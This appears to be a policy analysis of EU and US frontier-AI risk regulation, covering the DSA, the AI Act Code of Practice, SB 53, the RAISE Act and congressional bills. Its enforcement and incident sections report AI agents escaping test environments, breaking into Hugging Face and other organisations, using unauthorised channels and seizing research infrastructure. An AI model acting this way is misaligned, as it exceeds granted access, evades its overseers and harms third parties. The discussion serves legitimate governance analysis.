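Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, and before launching a feature that could greatly affect the risks, each service must assess four groups of "systemic risks":

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression;
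- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being.

The service must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the algorithm that recommends videos.

The law does not define civic discourse or explain how to measure damage to it. Much of the harm is also diffuse. Millions of posts together may make a country's politics more hostile, and a teenager's poor sleep may have causes other than a phone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) classes the platforms' duties as duties to use care and skill rather than to achieve an outcome. A platform can therefore comply even if public debate gets worse, just as TotalEnergies can comply even if the planet warms.

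The platforms made their first assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024. Many reports score each risk before and after accounting for the company's existing safeguards, which they describe at length. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that the reports focused on harmful material posted by users and paid too little attention to the platforms' own design, including their recommendation algorithms. It also said the reports contained too little data for outsiders to check whether the safeguards worked. These groups want stricter enforcement, but readers can easily verify the complaint about data. A drop in a risk score from "high" to "low" is weak evidence that safeguards work if the company chose the scale and did not publish its measurements.

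Each platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Large accountancy firms carried out many of the first audits. They mostly checked whether a company had a process and followed it, which is easier than judging whether the process reduced harm. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned little about the most disputed matters. The overall opinions are also hard to interpret, because a negative finding on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative.

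The Commission's quickest success under the two articles concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in spring 2024, and the Commission suspected that the company had not first assessed whether the rewards were addictive. It opened a case in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The Commission had a simple question to ask, which was whether TikTok had done an assessment before the launch.

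Cases about the quality of an assessment take longer. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping site Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products, partly because it relied on general information about the industry instead of data about its own site. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications affect users' well-being. It said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. The Commission has also investigated how TikTok handled risks to elections, after Romania annulled a presidential vote in December 2024.

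By the end of 2025 the Commission had not fined any platform under Articles 34 and 35. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X that December, was for misleading account verification, keeping an inadequate record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The rules X broke are specific, which makes a breach much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

ChatGPT now has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and must meet the stricter DSA duties by the end of December 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI will then have to assess the service under the DSA and the models behind it under the AI Act.

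### Which AI models the duties cover

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

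Legislators had no simple measure of capability, so they used computing power as a rough substitute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. For a language model, a common estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

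Article 55 gives developers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The threshold covers more models as developers use more computing power. The independent experts who drafted guidance on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or also consider models' capabilities. Either change would let the regulator concentrate on the most dangerous models. But a model that thousands of businesses depend on could then escape the duties because a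 better one exists.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out a method in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, and companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

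A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage risk. Within five business days of confirming the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that it is inadequate. Before releasing a model, the company works through five steps.

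To identify systemic risks, the company lists the risks that the model could pose, starting from the broad types of harm in the Act. It examines their nature and sources and decides which are systemic. It must also include four risks that the Code specifies, regardless of its own assessment. It then writes scenarios for how each risk on the final list could cause harm.

To analyse a risk, the company tests the model and gathers other information, such as research, incident records and forecasts. It uses these to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. For cyberattacks, it might test whether the model can break into a practice network, then consider how much this would help a real attacker.

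The company decides by comparing the results with limits it set in advance, and it must leave a margin for error. Developers define their own tiers of risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A lower tier might describe a model that can explain textbook chemistry, and a higher one a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit who can use it. It must also protect the model against theft.

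The company sends the AI Office a report on the model and its safeguards. It keeps monitoring the model after release and must report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

The decision step is probably the weakest, because the company that wants to sell the model also decides how much risk is acceptable. Schwarcz would have the government estimate what a bank's collapse would cost the public, so that directors could not choose a convenient figure. The Code requires no equivalent government estimate, although the AI Office can challenge a company's limits.

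### From society as a whole to four risks

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were compulsory, and these remain in the final version:

| Specified risk | What developers must look for |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help that makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging |
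| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion or deception that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The drafters had good practical reasons to narrow the list. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a toxin, but cannot test how the model will affect society as a whole. The legal definition also covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, whereas a simple scoring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model.

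Developers must still consider the wider categories at the start of the process. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) lists societal well-being and harm to democratic processes among these, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. But a developer must analyse those four every time, while it can stop considering a wider risk if it decides for itself that the risk is not systemic. A company with limited time will probably concentrate on the four compulsory risks.

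### Would the Code catch a gradual loss of influence?

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more functions, is a difficult case for the Code because it may involve no accident, attack or malfunction. It does not fit any of the Code's four specified risks, not even loss of control, since every model could remain under its operator's control.

Developers are most likely to identify this risk through the open-ended search in the first step. Harm to democratic processes is one of the types of risk to consider, and the Code's preamble encourages developers to take account of how quickly people are adopting AI. A conscientious developer could forecast how much work and decision-making its customers will hand over to its model.

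The developer could also easily drop the risk at the same step by arguing that customers choose what to automate, that rival models would do the same work, and that older models already replace some staff, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Paris court rejected a similar argument from TotalEnergies about its customers' emissions, but the French law does not require a risk to be specific to a company's most advanced products.

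Even if the risk stayed on the list, the developer would assess only its own contribution. Suppose that citizens would lose most of their influence over a government once AI made half of its administrative decisions, and that ten companies' models each make 6 per cent of them. Each company could truthfully report that its model is far below the danger level, although together the models make 60 per cent of the decisions. Few safeguards would help, since a company whose model refused lawful office work would lose customers to its competitors. And because the loss of influence would be gradual, there would be no particular day on which a company had an incident to report.

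The AI Office is better placed to notice, because it receives reports from many developers and could combine their figures. It would first have to ask for comparable figures, such as how many benefit claims or job applications each model decides. There is a precedent in the DSA, under which a board of national regulators publishes a yearly report on risks that recur across platforms. OpenAI's DSA assessment of ChatGPT could also cover some effects on civic discourse, though only for that service.

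### Risks that arise between systems

The difficulty of adding up many small contributions is part of a broader criticism of the AI Act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI systems are complex systems, whose parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to predict. A small failure in such a system can cascade, as when a power cut brings down the internet connections that control the grid and so causes more power cuts. They think the Act's definition of systemic risk largely leaves this out.

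Reed and colleagues give an example from finance. Companies may use AI agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data. The agents could then adopt the same strategy without agreeing to, and if they all sold at once, prices could collapse. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own tests. Bank regulators overlooked a similar danger before 2008. Many firms also rely on a few suppliers of models and computing, so a fault at one supplier could disrupt them all.

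The criticism of the definition itself is somewhat overstated. Kolt and colleagues quote its list of harms but leave out the words about risks spreading at scale. The Act's preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect a whole city, and the Code's appendices cover cascading harm and possible collusion between a model and other AI systems. But all these provisions start from a single model. A developer can run a thousand copies of its own agent in a simulated market, but it cannot test them alongside a rival's unreleased agent.

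The AI Office could organise such a test by putting several developers' agents in the same simulated crisis, much as the Federal Reserve does with large banks. Reed and colleagues note that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests for AI in finance by the end of 2026.

Kolt and colleagues also want regulators to act on incomplete evidence when harm could spread quickly. If the damage doubles every week, waiting four weeks for a final study makes it 16 times as large, while the burden of an extra safeguard may grow only in proportion to the time it is in place. This is a good argument for acting on early test results when a model is about to control a power grid. It is less useful when nobody knows whether the harm would grow this way, because many false alarms could also create a large burden.

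Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and argues that better risk assessments cannot solve the problem. Companies adapt to rules, such as by splitting a product into parts that each fall below a threshold, so the harm moves to areas regulators are not monitoring. Paz would have regulators treat each rule as an experiment, testing it in simulations first and then revising it. The advice is sensible, but the ozone treaty suggests Paz is too pessimistic about conventional rules. The treaty achieved its main aim even though manufacturers turned to HFCs.

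### Are the duties too vague?

Extending the duties to cover interactions between systems would strengthen a different objection, that companies cannot tell what the duties require. A developer might reasonably ask how many possible harms to "society as a whole" it has to investigate. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate the probability or impact of a bad outcome. On this view, a company that estimates them anyway may only be presenting a guess as a measurement.

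Breaches of vague duties are also hard to punish. Reed and colleagues point out that even good risk management reduces risk without removing it, so a regulator will struggle to justify a severe penalty for one failure. They add that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the company, which gives companies a reason to monitor less carefully. The Code addresses this disincentive only slightly, by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

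Kolt and colleagues defend open-ended standards by arguing that detailed rules cannot anticipate every way a complex system might fail. The Code also makes the duty more specific and accepts estimates in words where numbers would mislead. This is a fair answer to Fry, because a company can explain why it considers a danger serious without inventing a probability.

The DSA cases suggest that regulators can enforce these duties when a company fails obviously, for example by launching a product without an assessment or ignoring its own data. It would be much harder to show that a thorough assessment reached the wrong conclusion about civic discourse. The AI Act reduces the unfairness to companies by allowing fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission can also order specific measures first and fine a company that disobeys, which is similar to the French vigilance law.

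### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three main powers of the AI Office: it can demand documents; evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary; and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 per cent.

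The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, but the Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks.

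The first test came almost immediately. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026).

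Sending questions to the whole industry was a sensible way to begin, because the answers will help the regulator learn what ordinary practice is and judge whether one company's precautions were unusually poor. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions cover security, external evaluation, monitoring of model use, and whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

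On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It has not yet decided whether either company broke the law. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU, which could matter because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level".

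### Whether the Act covers testing

Both companies may have a defence under the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment that its developer believed was closed.

If the Commission argued that the tests took place in real-world conditions as soon as the agents reached real systems, the companies would probably have the stronger case. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape very well.

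The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code likewise covers a model's whole life, including development before release. If the exemption excluded everything before release, the word "development" would have much less effect. But it could still cover further training of a model already on the market, so this argument is not conclusive either.

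Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the exemption fairly well. A developer could hardly claim it for testing a model it already sold in the EU. The Commission could also focus on the company's procedures. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

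A broad exemption for research and testing would leave a serious gap. Slabe's proposed offence avoids this by counting internal use as deployment. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the AI Act needs an update to cover models still in testing. A narrow amendment could keep ordinary research exempt but require developers to contain their most capable models during tests, monitor them and report any escape.

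## AI catastrophe laws in California and New York and bills in Congress

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state adopted a milder law requiring developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. New York has since adopted a similar law. Some members of Congress want to go further than either state, and one of their proposals would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

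### The duty California rejected

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included equally serious harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

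Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a court would have compared the developer's precautions with those a sensible developer would take. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, and could have sought a fine if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

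Other duties in the bill were easier to check. Developers would have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off a training run, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the system.

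Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it did not account for how people used a model, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one.

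The objection about size has some merit, because many of the biological tools that could help people make weapons are small. But a law that covers only some dangerous models still reduces the danger from those models, and the legislature could have added others later. The objection about use is more persuasive for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. It matters a lot whether a landlord uses a model to choose tenants or to write advertisements, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for.

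### How disclosure replaced reasonable care

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A second bill, SB 53, put these ideas into law. Legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

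In September 2025, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which still selects models by computing power despite his earlier objection to that approach. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

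A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, and how it uses outside testers. The framework must also cover security, incident response, and risks from models the developer uses only internally. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

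The company must follow its framework, so the duty is preventive, but the company largely decides what the duty requires. The Assembly committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans, and the final law does not either. Suppose one developer promises an outside test of every new model and another says it arranges them when it considers them useful. If both release a model without an outside test, only the first has clearly broken the law.

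This gives lawyers a reason to keep promises modest. A company can later weaken its promises, but public pressure discourages this because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue over breaches of these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company with revenue in the billions, and one fiftieth of the possible SB 1047 fine for a first violation in the example above. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so, because its penalty clause covers only large ones.

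The Act does not give the attorney general the power to send in inspectors. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The campaign group wants stricter rules, but its reading of the text is fair.

Whistleblower protection is therefore important, and it is fairly strong. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

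The main weakness of this protection is that the California Legislature limited it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an AI agent using an unauthorised message board might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect them if they reported illegal conduct.

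### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and she signed the final version in March 2026. That version replaces the ban with requirements for published frameworks and reports, and it omits outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

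| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Who can revise the details | Mainly the legislature | A new state office, by making rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

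New York's law is stronger in one important respect, since a new office within the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could learn from incidents and ask for better information without waiting for the legislature. Developers must also register with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but the Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

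### What a numerical threshold gains and loses

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

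The numbers make the duty easier to apply. A developer knows which outcomes its framework must address and does not have to investigate every possible harm to society. After an accident, officials can count the dead and add up the damage. Companies also get fair warning, which the French vigilance law lacked when the Constitutional Council struck out its fines.

But the words "single incident" exclude large losses that are spread across separate incidents. Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, breaks into 500 companies in unconnected incidents and causes $10 million of damage to each. The total damage is $5 billion, five times the threshold, but none of it counts because each incident causes only a hundredth of the threshold amount.

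The statute does not define "incident." If one flaw in the model led to all 500 break-ins over a weekend, the attorney general could argue that they were a single incident. That argument would be much harder to make if the break-ins had different causes and happened months apart.

A legislature could instead add up the damage each model causes in a year. In this example, the model would cross the threshold at the 101st break-in. The usual objection to adding up losses, that any widely used product causes many ordinary accidents, is fairly weak here because the law covers only weapons, serious crimes and loss of control. The total would not include every customer who followed bad advice. An annual total would still miss the gradual loss of human influence, which may involve no crime or property damage.

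The threshold is also imprecise because it specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. A 1 per cent chance of $2 billion in damage may well count as a catastrophic risk, while a near-certain loss of $900 million does not, although its expected cost is about 45 times as high ($900 million rather than $20 million). Lawmakers worried mainly about tail risks can defend this choice, but developers must still decide whether a chance of one in a thousand, or one in a million, is "material". The engineers who modelled Yucca Mountain, by contrast, had an explicit cut-off of 1 in 100 million a year.

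Under the definition, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. If AI agents set off a stock market crash, shareholders' losses would not bring the crash within the definition, however large they were.

### Whether state law covered the Hugging Face break-in

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which California, New York and Illinois define identically. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The definition covers four kinds of event:

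- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- people lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

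In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, but they did far less damage than the first three categories require. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the fourth arguably did not apply either. Their article first appeared in Lawfare within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

They consider each of the three conditions in the fourth category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was small, and most improvements in AI models increase their potential for harm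 to some degree.

OpenAI's later account makes a duty to report somewhat more plausible. It describes agents that shared discoveries through unauthorised channels and took control of part of the company's research infrastructure, which suggests deception and an escape from control. A lawyer for the state could add that similar attacks on a power grid might cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the company would still have to make a contestable legal judgement about whether it had to report anything.

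As Arnold and Llerena point out, this gets the order wrong, because officials need the report to judge whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. Even so, a report would contain little information, since California asks only for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily published more than this. It also notified the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

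Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change what officials know about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures. An agency could revise the list and investigate after a report. To limit the burden, companies could report less urgent events periodically and in anonymised form, and the state would keep trade secrets confidential.

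This would produce far better information, though companies could dispute what counts as "unexpected" almost as easily as what counts as "deceptive". A law could set a more concrete trigger by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to a computer system that its developer had not authorised it to use. A company could apply this rule within hours, without having to work out what the model intended. The rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and perhaps the earlier warning signs in May, when agents reached the internet from tests that should have been isolated.

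### Three proposals in Congress

Federal legislators at first seemed more likely to weaken the state laws than to strengthen them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would mainly require developers to publish information about their models, have risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with more demanding requirements for larger developers.

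That version would have overridden the transparency, audit and reporting rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warned that this override did not depend on the new federal duties staying in force. If a court had struck down those duties, the state rules would still have been overridden, with no federal replacement.

The incidents that summer changed the debate. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to leave states free to do more. By early December, Congress had three proposals that would preserve stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating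 advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Who tests the models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Disclosure and outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Sponsored by Trahan, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
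| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |

The difference between requiring approval and having a power to block matters most when the regulator is short of time. Suppose it can examine ten models a year and developers finish thirty. If every model needs approval, twenty have to wait, which delays developers and their customers even when the models are harmless. If the regulator can only block models it has found dangerous, twenty go on sale unexamined, and any dangerous ones among them could harm people.

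A rule requiring approval before release would also fail to cover some dangerous models. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the rule would not have applied to it. The SAFE AI Act would address this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

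The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three to address the speed of development directly. The Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. The Center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to check than limits on capabilities, since a company could choose tests on which its models improve slowly.

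In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the bill as a minimum that states can exceed, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.

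None of the three is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help bills from Democratic sponsors, but those bills will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

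The White House has meanwhile acted without Congress. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, its Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. A statute would be harder for a later president to abandon.

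California may again be the first to legislate. On 7 December its senators introduced a package of bills that includes a moratorium on self-improving AI, new safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### The case against legislating for imagined futures

Dickinson draws on history to argue that laws aimed at speculative future dangers become outdated and entrench incumbents. Legislators tend to picture future technology as a larger version of today's, and their rules remain in force when it develops differently. The companies that already dominate the industry are best placed to shape those rules and pay for compliance.

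American history supports both parts of this argument. In 1986 Congress allowed investigators to obtain some emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Online storage was expensive then, so a message left on a server that long seemed abandoned. Twenty years later people routinely kept all their email online, but the rule was still in the statute. Entrenchment was worse in aviation. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes between states, and it admitted no new major carriers.

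The risk of entrenchment is low under SB 53 because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The risk is much higher under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act. If approval took six months and cost $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford the expense, but a start-up might run out of money before it could sell anything.

SB 53 is more likely to become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need a quarter as many in two years. A new developer could then train an equally capable model and stay well below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Removing the attorney general's power over the definition therefore looks like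 a mistake.

Dickinson's argument is therefore a good reason to make laws easy to revise. The ozone treaty lasted because its parties could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. But an agency with wide powers can use them to protect the companies it regulates, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. A regular review that can remove duties as well as add them would reduce this danger.

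Howell's more basic objection is that risk management cannot prevent what nobody can foresee, because a company cannot assess or reduce a risk that nobody has thought of. SB 53 is especially open to this criticism because it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. A developer could fully follow its own published framework and still cause a new kind of disaster, after the framework had reassured people for years.

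Some precautions work without detailed foresight. An engineer who fits a relief valve to a boiler does not need to know what will make the pressure rise. Isolating a model during tests, recording what it does and being able to shut it down would limit the damage from many kinds of failure. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but SB 53 does not. The shutdown plans in the new California package may be more useful against unknown dangers than longer risk assessments, because a shutdown does not depend on predicting the failure.

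Howell's objection still holds for a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, or whose copies are already on computers its developer does not control. Shutdown plans would be of little use in either case. But the objection fits the Hugging Face incident less well than it first appears, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, and better internal reporting might have been enough.

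### Building a regulator before the rules

Supporters of early legislation can accept much of this criticism. They argue that governments need to learn about AI long before they can write good rules for it, and that they should start hiring before a catastrophe happens.

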